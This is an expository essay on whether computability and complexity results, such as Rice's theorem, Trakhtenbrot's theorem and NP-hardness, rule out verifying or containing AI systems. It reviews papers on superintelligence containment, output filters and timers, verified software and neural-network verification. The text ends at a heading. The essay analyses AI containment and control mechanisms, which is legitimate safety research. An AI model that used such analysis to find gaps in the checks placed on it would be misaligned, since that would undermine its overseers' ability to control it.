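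Critch applies the theorem to the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Here the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

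FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself when the limit k is sufficiently large. One would expect both searches to fail, because each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. According to Critch, none of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked gave the right answer with a valid argument. To prove the result, let p(k) be "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. T can prove this for every k, so by Critch's theorem p(k) is true for all sufficiently large k.

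An earlier program by Moshe Tennenholtz cooperated only with exact copies of itself, so adding a comment to one copy's code was enough to make them defect. FairBot can cooperate with programs written differently, as long as they also cooperate when they find a proof that their opponent will. The theorem does not make this practical, because the time an exhaustive search takes grows exponentially with k.

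### AI theorem provers

AI systems now find formal proofs that are far too long to find by exhaustive search. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote the proof largely autonomously in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof was 129 pages long but relied on many earlier results (Bailey, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026).

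Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who was running a five-year project to formalise the theorem, compiled Claude's proof and confirmed that it is valid. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he says the proof is over 13.4 million lines long. The theorem itself fits on one line, though a much shorter formal proof may exist. Buzzard thinks mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about the theorem from the result, because the formalisation follows the published argument. He thinks it does show that machines can now formalise thousands of pages of difficult mathematics, and he expects them to find gaps in the literature.

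In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a day later. This goes further because there was no known proof to translate. Successes like these weaken Buss's premise that mathematics is inherently hard for machines, but they don't show that P equals NP, which would require an algorithm that is fast on every formula.

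AI provers don't change what is provable or make provability decidable. An AI prover can find a proof of millions of lines by trying promising steps, and a small checker can then confirm the result. If the prover fails, the statement may be false, it may be independent of the theory, or it may have a proof that the prover missed. An engineer whose AI prover fails to verify a program therefore can't rule out even a short proof, whereas a failed search by Gödel's imagined machine would have ruled out every proof of up to n symbols.

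## Does Rice's theorem show that AI systems cannot be verified?

No. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it behaves safely. It doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe, and engineers do this for programs they have designed with a proof in mind. Several researchers have nevertheless used the theorem to argue that nobody could verify or contain an advanced AI system.

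### The theorem and its proof

A *behavioural property* of a program depends only on what output, if any, the program gives for each input. "Returns 0 on every input" is a behavioural property, but "has fewer than 100 lines" is not, because a short program and a long one can compute the same thing. "Stops within 1,000 steps on input 5" is also not a behavioural property, and we can check it by running the program for 1,000 steps.

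Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has the property. Suppose somebody had written such an algorithm, `has_property`. Let `loop` be a program that runs forever on every input, and suppose it lacks the property. (If `loop` has it, we can use the opposite property, which is just as easy to decide.) Let `g` be any program that has the property. We could then write the following program.

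```
def halts(p, x):
    t = the program "on input n, run p on x, then return g(n)"
    return has_property(t)
```

If p stops on input x, t gives the same outputs as g, so it has the property. If p runs forever, t never reaches g and behaves like `loop`, so it lacks the property. Thus `halts` would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. `halts` only writes out the text of t and passes it on, without ever running t.

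The same construction works for unsafe actions:

```
def t(n):
    run p on x, cut off from the outside world
    unsafe_action()
```

Given any program p and input x, we can write a second program that acts unsafely exactly when p stops on x. An algorithm that could tell whether any given program is unsafe would therefore also solve the halting problem.

Unsafe programs are listable, because we can run every program on every input for more and more steps and write down each one that acts unsafely. If safe programs were listable too, we could decide which programs are safe, and Rice's theorem rules that out. So, as with unprovable statements, no kind of machine-checkable certificate covers all safe programs. A theory that never certifies an unsafe program must leave some safe ones uncertified.

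*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) applies Rice's theorem to the question of whether an "intelligent moral machine" could compute a given function. It cautions that the theorem doesn't rule out deciding particular cases.

### Can a superintelligence be contained?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known AI version of the argument. It defines containment as a strategy that stops a machine from running program R on input D if this would harm humans, and allows it otherwise. Such a strategy needs a function Harm(R, D) that always correctly decides whether running R on D would harm humans. The paper's program HaltHarm runs a Turing machine that is isolated from the world, then harms humans. It does harm exactly when the Turing machine halts, so Harm would solve the halting problem.

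This result is about arbitrary programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the superintelligence can simulate any Turing machine on any input, and that its programming language includes an operation that harms humans. They conclude that containment is incomputable and that, at best, we would have to accept an arbitrarily small but positive error rate.

Under these assumptions, however, it is easy to tell that the machine is unsafe, because some input will make it run a program that harms humans. But no algorithm can determine which inputs are harmless.

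The conclusion about error rates doesn't follow either. A controller could block every input unless it has a proof that the input is harmless. If the proofs are sound, this controller never lets a harmful input through. It will block some harmless inputs, so it doesn't achieve containment as the paper defines it, but those are its only errors.

Alfonseca and colleagues say that existing techniques can verify only highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. They argue that these techniques would be useless for a superintelligence, which would take the state of the world as its input and work on problems such as epidemics and poverty. They may be right, but this is a claim about engineering that Rice's theorem doesn't support.

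They also use the busy beaver problem to illustrate how hard prediction is. When they wrote, there were about 40 Turing machines with five states that nobody had proved to run forever. The bbchallenge collaboration has since settled them all.

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, call Rice's theorem an ideal tool for finding limits on what one can deduce about AI, "within its assumptions". They conclude that such results rule out 100% guarantees of security. Their conclusion holds for a procedure that has to handle every program. But a proof about a single program can cover every input, although it guarantees only what the specification states.

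### Does it help if the system always halts?

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary AI models. They represent human values by a *judge*, a program that takes an input and the model's output and approves or rejects the output. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can tell for every model whether the judge would approve all the model's outputs. They therefore propose building AI systems from parts proved to be aligned, using only operations that preserve alignment.

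They also propose that AI systems should always halt, and claim that this makes alignment and other properties decidable. As a general claim, this is false. Take any program p and input x, and consider this function:

```
def f(n):
    run p on x for n steps
    if p has stopped:
        return "bad"
    else:
        return "good"
```

f stops on every input. If the judge approves only "good", it approves every output of f exactly when p runs forever on x. An algorithm that could decide whether the judge approves all outputs of a program that always halts would therefore solve the halting problem.

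Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, proves a version of this for a language in which the number of times each loop repeats is fixed before the loop starts. Every program in this language halts, but deciding whether a given program returns 0 on every input is exactly as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program runs forever.

Guaranteed halting does make some behavioural properties decidable. For example, we can find out whether a program returns 0 on input 5 by running it. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Hoyrup, 2015) determines exactly which properties are decidable for languages of this kind, some of which are surprising. If we number the programs of the language 0, 1, 2 and so on, we can ask whether, for every n, the first n outputs of a given program match those of some program numbered n or lower. For program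 number 500, this is true from n = 500 onwards because the program matches itself, so we only have to check the smaller values of n, which we can do by running programs. The property is therefore decidable, even though no finite number of outputs is enough to establish it.

Melo's claim becomes true if a single limit on the number of steps applies to all inputs. A program that always stops within a million steps can read at most a million symbols of its input, so there are only finitely many cases to check, though possibly too many to check in practice. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that stops an AI agent after a fixed number of steps, and they note that a network whose inputs are L bits long has only 2^L possible inputs.

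They also suggest a utility function in which the penalty for running keeps growing until it exceeds any possible reward. This is weaker than a counter, which stops the system whatever it is doing. The penalty makes the system halt only if it maximises that utility function, which would itself need to be verified.

Their other proposal is a filter. The judge checks each output before it leaves the system. If the judge rejects the output, the filter replaces it with a default output that the judge is known to approve. Every output that leaves the system is therefore approved, however the model works. The judge only has to assess each output as it is produced, rather than predict all the model's outputs. We don't need a proof that the model halts, because a timer can trigger the default output if the model takes too long.

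The filter guarantees only that the judge approves each output, and Melo and colleagues regard defining the judge as the main difficulty. An agent that acts repeatedly could also do harm through a series of outputs that each look acceptable, unless the judge takes earlier outputs into account.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) described a related design, called Simplex, which pairs a complex, error-prone module with a simple, verified backup. According to the paper, building AI systems that are correct by construction would probably be difficult or impossible in many situations, partly because verification is usually undecidable.

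Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, rejects Melo's proposal for a different reason. He accepts that exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe. But a system that modifies itself might take on any of infinitely many finite configurations, so he thinks a guarantee has to cover all of them. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure.

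Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Rice's, is about a whole class of questions. Many individual statements about all finite structures are easy to prove. For example, we can prove by induction on the number of people that every finite queue has a last person. Whether a particular self-modifying system can be proved safe depends on the system.

### The reply from Cambridge and from Omohundro

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied to Alfonseca's paper soon after it appeared. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, we can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

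CSER also questions the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run any program. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any computation, but people have reasons for choosing which ones they carry out. Engineers could likewise build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subprograms, even if it surpasses people at every task they routinely face.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who proposed in a 2023 paper with Max Tegmark that AI systems should be provably safe, gives much the same reply to an objection he often hears, that the halting problem makes it impossible to verify software in general. He answers that we don't need to, because we can design our systems to be verifiable.

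I find no error in this reply as an answer to Rice's theorem, but it

 depends on engineers controlling which programs a system runs. Modern coding agents write tests and run them on their own, as *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes. CSER also accepts that a program can be predictable in principle and still be so complex that it has unintended consequences.

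### Designing programs for verification

Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that always stops, certifies every safe program and certifies no unsafe one. Engineers usually keep the last requirement, called *soundness*, and give up certifying every safe program. A verifier can stay sound by answering "don't know" in difficult cases.

For example, a verifier might check for division by zero by tracking only whether each quantity is positive, negative or zero. Let n be any whole number. The verifier can certify 1/(n × n + 1), because n × n is at least 0 and adding 1 makes it positive. The denominator of 1/(n × n − n + 1) is also never 0, but the verifier has to return "don't know" because the signs alone don't show whether n × n − n could be −1. A more elaborate verifier could certify this program too, but by Rice's theorem every sound verifier that always stops will fail to certify some safe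 programs.

Another approach is to restrict the programming language. Many languages reject any program containing an instruction to add a number to a piece of text, even if the instruction would never run. This rule concerns the program's text, so a compiler can check it, and no program that passes will ever attempt such an addition. However, the compiler also rejects some harmless programs.

For programs with loops, the main tool is the *loop invariant*, a condition that is true when the loop starts and stays true after each pass. Here is a controller that runs forever and adjusts a valve in response to a sensor:

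```
level = 50
while True:
    r = read_sensor()
    if r > 0 and level < 100:
        level = level + 1
    if r < 0 and level > 0:
        level = level - 1
    set_valve(level)
```

Suppose the specification is that the valve setting must always be between 0 and 100. The initial setting, 50, is within these limits. If the setting is within them before a pass, it is still within them afterwards, because the program raises it only when it is below 100 and lowers it only when it is above 0. By induction, the setting stays within the limits forever for all of the infinitely many possible sequences of sensor readings, and we can prove this without testing any of them.

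Finding an invariant can take ingenuity. Suppose a program starts with x = 0 and keeps adding 2, and we want to prove that x is never 3. We can use the invariant "x is even", which stays true when 2 is added and implies that x is not 3. "x is not 3" is too weak to be the invariant itself, because it is true of 1 but not of 1 + 2. No algorithm finds a suitable invariant for every safe program, but the person or AI system that wrote the program often knows why it works.

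*Proof-carrying code*, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996, uses this knowledge. Whoever supplies a program must also supply a proof that it meets the specification. The computer that receives them checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof passes. It only has to determine whether a given text is a valid proof, which is decidable, and doesn't have to work out how the program behaves. Omohundro considers this approach very important for AI, because a trusted checker could let us safely use programs and designs from an AI system that we don't trust.

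According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), machine-checked proofs can cover an enormous amount of software, though no machine can find them for every statement.

### Verified software, including software written by AI

A presentation by Lean (2026) gives the example of SampCert, which Amazon Web Services uses in a data-analysis product called Clean Rooms. SampCert generates random noise added to statistics so that they reveal very little about any one person. This protection depends on the noise having the right probability distribution, which no finite number of test runs can establish exactly. More than 12,000 lines of Lean prove that SampCert's algorithms produce the right distributions. The verified code also generates one common type of noise more than twice as fast as another library, diffprivlib.

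AI systems can now write programs and proofs. In one project, AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean in about a week and wrote 32,000 lines of proof, according to AI Engineer (2026). De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, presents the resulting theorem in *Lean*: at every compression level, compressing and then decompressing a file smaller than 1 GiB gives back the original file. The number of such files has about 2.6 billion digits, so nobody could test them all.

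*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attempt to break this library with 105 million test runs. The tests found no memory errors in the application code, but they found two bugs, both in parts that the proofs don't cover.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 43 larger projects with a total of 2,705 specifications. The agents had to write the code and prove in Lean that it met every specification. The best configuration fully solved 27 projects, and no configuration fully solved 10 of the others. Agents sometimes replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one that met the same specifications, which is what Omohundro recommends. On harder projects, their changes to one part of the code often broke proofs elsewhere.

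*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a system that writes specifications and proofs for existing software with almost no human involvement. On three codebases it produced more than 1,200 theorems, and it found real bugs in a drone autopilot.

Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can tell, for every pair of programs, whether the two compute the same thing. But the agents in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) rewrite programs to run faster and prove the new versions equivalent to the originals. The agents can choose rewrites that they can prove correct, so they don't need a method that works for every pair.

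Most AI-written software still lacks such proofs. In early 2026, Anthropic used AI agents to write a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks, and *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) noted that nobody was formally verifying it.

### One program in every environment

A theory may be unable to prove or refute a safety claim even when the claim is about a single program. "This program never acts unsafely in any environment" is a universal statement covering infinitely many possible inputs. Gumbau Mezquita argues on these grounds that an AI system could be safe even though the theory we have chosen can't prove it.

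One such program searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, like the earlier program, but acts unsafely instead of stopping if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, the program never acts unsafely, but ZFC can't prove this.

When a statement of this kind is independent of a consistent theory that extends Q, the program is safe. If it ever acted unsafely, the run up to that point would be a finished computation, and we could use it to refute the statement in the theory. Independence can therefore keep us from certifying a safe program, but it can't lead us to certify an unsafe one. Proving independence isn't an easier way to certify the program, since that would amount to proving that the program is safe. None of this applies to requirements such as "the program eventually answers every request", which no finished run can refute.

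Independence can also arise in a sensible design. Suppose a computer runs any program that comes with a valid ZFC proof that the program never acts unsafely. If ZFC is consistent, the computer never runs an unsafe program, because ZFC would otherwise prove both that the program is safe and that it isn't. If ZFC is inconsistent, it proves that every program is safe, and the computer will run an unsafe one if given the proof. So the claim that the computer is safe is equivalent to Con(ZFC), and ZFC can't prove it.

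In practice this is a minor problem. Anyone who relies on proofs in ZFC already assumes that ZFC is consistent, and can add Con(ZFC) as an axiom. Alternatively, the computer could accept only proofs in PA. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, so it can also prove that this version of the computer is safe.

Independence can't arise if the input size and running time both have fixed limits. The statement then covers finitely many computations, all of which finish, so even Q can prove or refute it, although the proof may be too long to write down. Without such limits, independence matters most for systems that search without end or run other people's programs, because their safety can depend on almost any mathematical question.

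When a verifier returns "don't know", engineers usually can't tell whether the statement is independent or they have missed a proof. They may not need to know if they can change the program. They can add a time limit, put a filter in front of the unsafe action, or write a different program that meets the same specification and is easier to verify. They have much less freedom to change a trained neural network, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training.

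## Do the limits apply to finite computers and neural networks?

The halting problem is undecidable because programs may use unlimited memory. Every real computer has a fixed amount, and a single algorithm can determine whether any such machine stops or ever acts unsafely. The algorithm is far too slow for all but very small machines, so the obstacle for finite systems is computing time. Whether an algorithm can check every neural network of a given type depends on how the networks compute and how much they can store.

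### Machines with fixed memory

A machine with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states. If it takes no input, each state determines the next, so we can find out everything it will ever do by running it for 2^M steps. If it is still running after that, it has been in some state twice and will repeat the same cycle forever.

If the machine receives inputs, a state can have several successors. We start from the initial state and keep adding every state the machine can reach in one more step, until no new states appear. The machine can act unsafely exactly when this collection contains an unsafe state. We can also use the states and the transitions between them to check whether the machine answers every request, and whether two machines always give the same outputs.

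PA can prove or disprove any safety claim about a machine with fixed memory. If the machine can reach an unsafe state, a run that reaches one disproves the claim. If it can't, the set of reachable states is an invariant, like the limits on the valve in the last section, and PA can prove by induction that the machine never leaves it.

Each extra bit of memory doubles the time needed to go through all the states. At a billion states per second, this takes about a second for 30 bits, 585 years for 64 bits and 40 trillion years for 100 bits. For a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, the number of states has about 39 billion digits.

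Probably no method is fast for every machine. If a short program describes the machine, deciding whether it ever reaches a given state is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer using memory polynomial in the length of the input. It includes all of NP, so a polynomial-time method for this question would prove that P equals NP. Particular machines can still be easy to check. For example, the proof about the valve is equally short whether the sensor readings take 8 bits or 800.

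### Networks with piecewise-linear units

A neural network consists of units that each multiply their inputs by fixed numbers called weights, add up the results and a constant, and apply an *activation function* to the sum. In a *feedforward* network, the units form layers, and each layer takes its inputs only from the layer before it, so the computation always ends after a fixed number of steps. The most common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. It is *piecewise linear*, because its graph consists of straight pieces.

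A typical verification question is whether any input within given linear limits produces an output that breaks given linear limits. This is decidable even though the inputs are usually treated as real numbers, which makes them infinitely many. Each ReLU unit is either on, passing its sum through, or off, returning 0. Once we fix which units are on, the output is a linear function of the input, and we can use linear programming to check in polynomial time whether a violating input exists. We can repeat this for every on/off pattern, but a network with 300 ReLU units has 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

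Guy Katz and colleagues announced in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, agreed with the result but found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues had used the violating input as the certificate, without showing that some violating input is short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLU units are on and which are off. This list takes one bit per unit, and linear programming can check it.

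The other half of the proof translates logical formulas into networks. Take the earlier example "(p or q) and (not p or not q)". Let x and y be inputs between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false", and let the network compute

2 − ReLU(1 − x − y) − ReLU(x + y − 1) + |x − ½| + |y − ½|,

where |x − ½| is ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x). The first ReLU term is 0 when x + y is at least 1, which makes "p or q" true. The second is 0 when x + y is at most 1, which makes "not p or not q" true. The last two terms add up to 1 only if x and y are both 0 or 1. The output can therefore reach 3 exactly when some choice of truth values makes the formula true, as x = 1 and y = 0 does here. Without the last two terms, x = y = ½ would pass as a solution although it corresponds to no choice. According to Sälzer and Lange, the original proof did not fully exclude in-between values of this sort.

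Sälzer and Lange proved that the question is already NP-hard for networks with one layer of ReLU units and one output. If the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit, the question can be answered in polynomial time, however large the rest of the network is.

A violating input is a short proof that a network is unsafe, but nobody knows of a kind of short proof that exists for every safe network. In technical terms, deciding whether a network is safe is coNP-complete. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) states a similar theorem for AI policies in general and concludes that checking a powerful AI could take longer than the age of the universe. That is possible, but such a theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't show that any particular network is hard to check, or that engineers can't train networks that are easy to check.

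### Smooth units and the exponential function

Other networks use smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, eˣ/(eˣ + 1), which rises gradually from 0 to 1. Nobody knows whether an algorithm can verify all of these networks exactly. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) considers networks that may combine ReLU, the sigmoid, the similar function tanh, and a unit that computes ln(1 + x) for positive x. It proves that verifying these networks is decidable if and only if the theory of the real numbers with addition, multiplication and eˣ is decidable. In the 1950s, Tarski asked whether that theory is decidable, after finding his procedure for addition and multiplication alone.

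One direction of the equivalence is simple: a formula with eˣ can describe every unit, so a decision procedure for the theory would also verify networks. For the other direction, networks have to express the theory's formulas. Logarithmic units can express multiplication, for example. Since ln(ab) = ln a + ln b, we can express c = ab for numbers greater than 1 by requiring one unit's output to equal the sum of two others. Alex Wilkie had already shown that every formula of the theory is equivalent to one that only states that certain numbers exist, and verification questions have the same form.

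Angus Macintyre and Wilkie proved that the theory of the real numbers with exponentiation is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture is an unproved statement about the algebraic relations that can hold between numbers and their exponentials. In *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (2026), Berarducci and Gallinaro proved under the same assumption that a simple list of axioms settles every statement of the theory. If the conjecture is true, a program that searches for both a proof and a refutation of a statement from these axioms would therefore always find one of them. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) still describes the theory's decidability as a conjecture.

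If we add the sine function and the number π as well, the theory is undecidable. The equation sin(πx) = 0 holds exactly when x is a whole number, so the theory can describe the runs of programs, which Tarski's original theory can't.

The open problem matters little in practice, because it concerns exact answers. Suppose we want to know whether the output can reach 0, and we accept "yes" if it gets within a small distance ε of 0. Isac and colleagues point out that this version is NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks. The difficult cases occur when the output touches a limit exactly without crossing it, and an engineer can avoid them by leaving a margin.

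### Networks that can simulate any program

A *recurrent* network uses values from one step as inputs to the next, so it can run for any number of steps. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that recurrent networks can simulate every Turing machine if their values can have unlimited digits, because one number can then store any amount of text.

For example, we can write the digit 3 for the symbol 1 and the digit 1 for the symbol 0, so that x = 0.313 stores 1, 0, 1. To put a 0 in front, the network divides x by 10 and adds 0.1, which gives 0.1313. To read the first symbol, it computes ReLU(10x − 2) − ReLU(10x − 3), which is 1 if the first digit is 3 and 0 if it is 1. To remove the first symbol, it multiplies x by 10 and subtracts the first digit. Two such numbers can replace a Turing machine's tape, one for each side of the machine's current square. An ordinary 64-bit number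 holds about 16 decimal digits, so on a real computer this tape would be full after about 16 symbols per side.

Current language models are *transformers*. A transformer reads a text, adds one *token* (a word or part of a word) to the end, and reads the result again. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) cites several proofs that transformers can simulate every Turing machine under idealised conditions, in one case with a fixed number of bits for each value. The text serves as the Turing machine's tape, so the model must be able to read text of any length.

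Rice's theorem applies to classes of networks like these as it does to programs, so no algorithm can determine for every network in the class whether it behaves safely.

### Language models and agents

A deployed language model has a fixed *context window*, the amount of text it can read at once, and stores each value in a fixed number of bits. Agarwal accepts that such a model is not Turing-complete, meaning that it can't simulate every Turing machine, and that only the NP-hardness result applies to it. If the model drops the oldest token whenever the window is full, the text in the window is its entire state, and checking every state would determine what the model can do. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million, there are 10^5,000,000 possible full windows.

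Even a perfect search would need a carefully chosen specification. Language models usually sample the next token from a distribution that gives almost every token at least a tiny probability. The claim "the model never produces this sentence" is therefore false for nearly every sentence, so a useful specification has to limit the sentence's probability instead.

When a model runs as an agent, other software lets it read and write files and run programs, so the context window is no longer its entire state. A one-terabyte disk adds 8 trillion bits to that state, but the number of possible states is still finite. If the agent can always obtain more storage, it can simulate any program by using its files as a Turing machine's tape. No algorithm can then determine, for every set of starting files, whether the agent will ever delete a particular file.

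Whether a computer is described as having finite or unlimited storage makes little difference to an engineer. Exhaustive search is impossible for 8 trillion bits or for unlimited storage, but a proof from an invariant can work for both. For example, a filter like the one Melo and colleagues proposed can block every attempt to write outside one folder, and engineers can prove that it does so whatever the model outputs.

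### What current tools can verify

Verifying the network itself is harder. The usual tools start with limits on the inputs and compute bounds on the values in each layer in turn, up to the output. These bounds are sound but often too wide. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) − x is always 0, but treating the two terms separately gives bounds of −1 and 1. Splitting the problem into x below ½ and x above ½ narrows the bounds to −½ and ½. The tool can also split on whether a particular ReLU unit is on or off. Enough splitting settles many questions, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

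Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how the leading tools performed in July 2026. These are some of the networks, with their sizes in *parameters*, which are the weights and constants set by training:

| Network | Parameters | What the tools had to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | rewording a sentence doesn't change its class |
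| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | the advice to turn meets given conditions |
| Small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 doesn't change the label |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | small changes to the image don't change the label |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values don't change the label |

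The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple tool settled 1,551, so many of the questions were easy. The organisers also tested the tools for errors by translating 100 logical formulas with known answers into ReLU networks, much as in the example above.

Harder questions still exceed the time limits. For six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions and failed to finish 2,994 of them, or 5%. For one network, it failed to finish 14%.

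Engineers can also design the network so that no search is necessary. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built image classifiers with one to two billion parameters in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, so the whole network can't either. If the top label's score exceeds every other score by at least m, no change to the image smaller than m/√2 can alter the label. This guarantee requires only one pass through the network, even though verifying arbitrary networks is NP-hard.

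All these guarantees about images concern small changes to a given picture. For language, the property to verify is much harder to write down. The sentence classifiers in the competition take as input a list of 30 numbers that a language model computed from the sentence. The tools verify the small classifier for a box of such lists, which contains the lists for known rewordings of the sentence. They don't verify the language model, and the list for another rewording could fall outside the box.

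### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and polynomial-time, for two independent reasons. One is that verification is hard, in the sense that if P and NP differ, no polynomial-time verifier gives the right answer for every ReLU network and every linear specification. This is correct and is enough to rule out a verifier with all three properties, but Agarwal goes too far in claiming the same hardness for every non-trivial alignment property. The property "the output on input 0 is positive" is non-trivial, because it is true of some networks and false of others, yet running the network once is enough to check it.

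The other reason is supposed to hold even if P equals NP. Agarwal argues that a fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs, and that for any finite set of tests there are a safe system and an unsafe one that give the same answers on all of them. A sound verifier must reject both, so it isn't complete, because it rejects a safe system.

This argument works only if the verifier is limited to the system's outputs. Agarwal illustrates it with a system that outputs 1 if x is greater than a number θ and 0 otherwise, and that counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Finitely many tests can fail to distinguish θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06. But θ is the system's only parameter, and a verifier that can read it only has to compare it with 0.05. This verifier is sound, complete and fast. Agarwal's own definition gives the verifier the system as its input and doesn't restrict it to tests.

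The claim about P and NP fails for the same reason. If P equalled NP, some algorithm could read a ReLU network's weights and decide in polynomial time whether the network satisfies any given linear specification, including one that covers infinitely many inputs.

Agarwal's experiment also uses the weights. Agarwal trained a small network with 32 ReLU units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. A tool that computes bounds layer by layer proved that the network does this on 49% of the square, a region containing infinitely many points. Agarwal presents the tool's failure to certify the whole square as confirmation of the theorem. But the network gave the right answer at only 95% of the test points, so the tool may have failed because the property doesn't hold everywhere in the square.

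The second theorem does hold for outsiders who can only send inputs to a system and look at its answers. They can't certify its behaviour on untested inputs without knowing more about how it works.

### Finite structures and self-modification

Gumbau Mezquita also derives a trilemma, but from the amount of computation needed to check finite systems and from Trakhtenbrot's theorem. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list exactly the statements that are true in every *finite structure*, a finite collection of objects with relations between them.

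The proof represents runs of programs as structures. For any Turing machine, we can write a statement about moments in time and squares on a tape. It describes the starting position and requires each moment to follow from the previous one by the machine's rules, with the machine stopping at some moment. A finite structure that satisfies this statement is a record of a finished run, so the negation is true in every finite structure exactly when the machine never stops. An algorithm that listed all statements true in every finite structure would therefore let us list all the machines that never stop, which no algorithm can do.

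A self-modifying system with a fixed memory of M bits stores its code in those bits, so rewriting the code just moves the system from one state to another. The search through at most 2^M states therefore already covers every version the system could become. Gumbau Mezquita applies the theorem to a self-modifying system because he thinks it could turn into any finite structure, but a system with fixed memory can't do that.

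If the memory can grow, the system may have infinitely many versions. But a guarantee only has to cover the versions the system can reach. The claim that all of these are safe is a single statement, and it may have a short proof despite Trakhtenbrot's theorem.

Gumbau Mezquita adds that checking even a fixed finite system can be PSPACE-hard, which agrees with the complexity results given earlier. He also says that if P and PSPACE differ, some specifications have no sub-exponential procedure. However, that assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures.

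His most original theorem extends Rice's theorem to self-modification. It concerns a fixed rule that turns each program into a successor whose behaviour depends only on the original program's behaviour. If the rule turns some safe program into an unsafe one, and also turns the program that never gives any output, which counts as unsafe, into an unsafe one, then no algorithm can tell for every program whether the rule leaves its safety status unchanged. This is because having the same safety status as one's successor is itself a behavioural property that some programs have and others lack, so Rice's theorem applies to it.

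The theorem is correct, but Gumbau Mezquita concludes from it that lasting certification is possible "only for systems that have stopped evolving semantically", that is, systems whose behaviour no longer changes. This doesn't follow. Call a program safe if it always stops and returns an even number, and consider this rule:

- If the program returns 0 on input 0, its successor returns twice what the program returns.
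- If the program returns any other number on input 0, its successor always returns 1.
- If the program never stops on input 0, its successor never stops on any input.

The rule meets all the conditions of the theorem. For example, it turns the safe program that always returns 2 into an unsafe one. If we start with the program that returns 2n on input n, its successors return 4n, 8n, 16n and so on, so the behaviour changes at every step. But every version returns 0 on input 0 and an even number on every input, and we can prove this for all of them by induction.

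## Do Gödel-style arguments show that AI cannot be certified?

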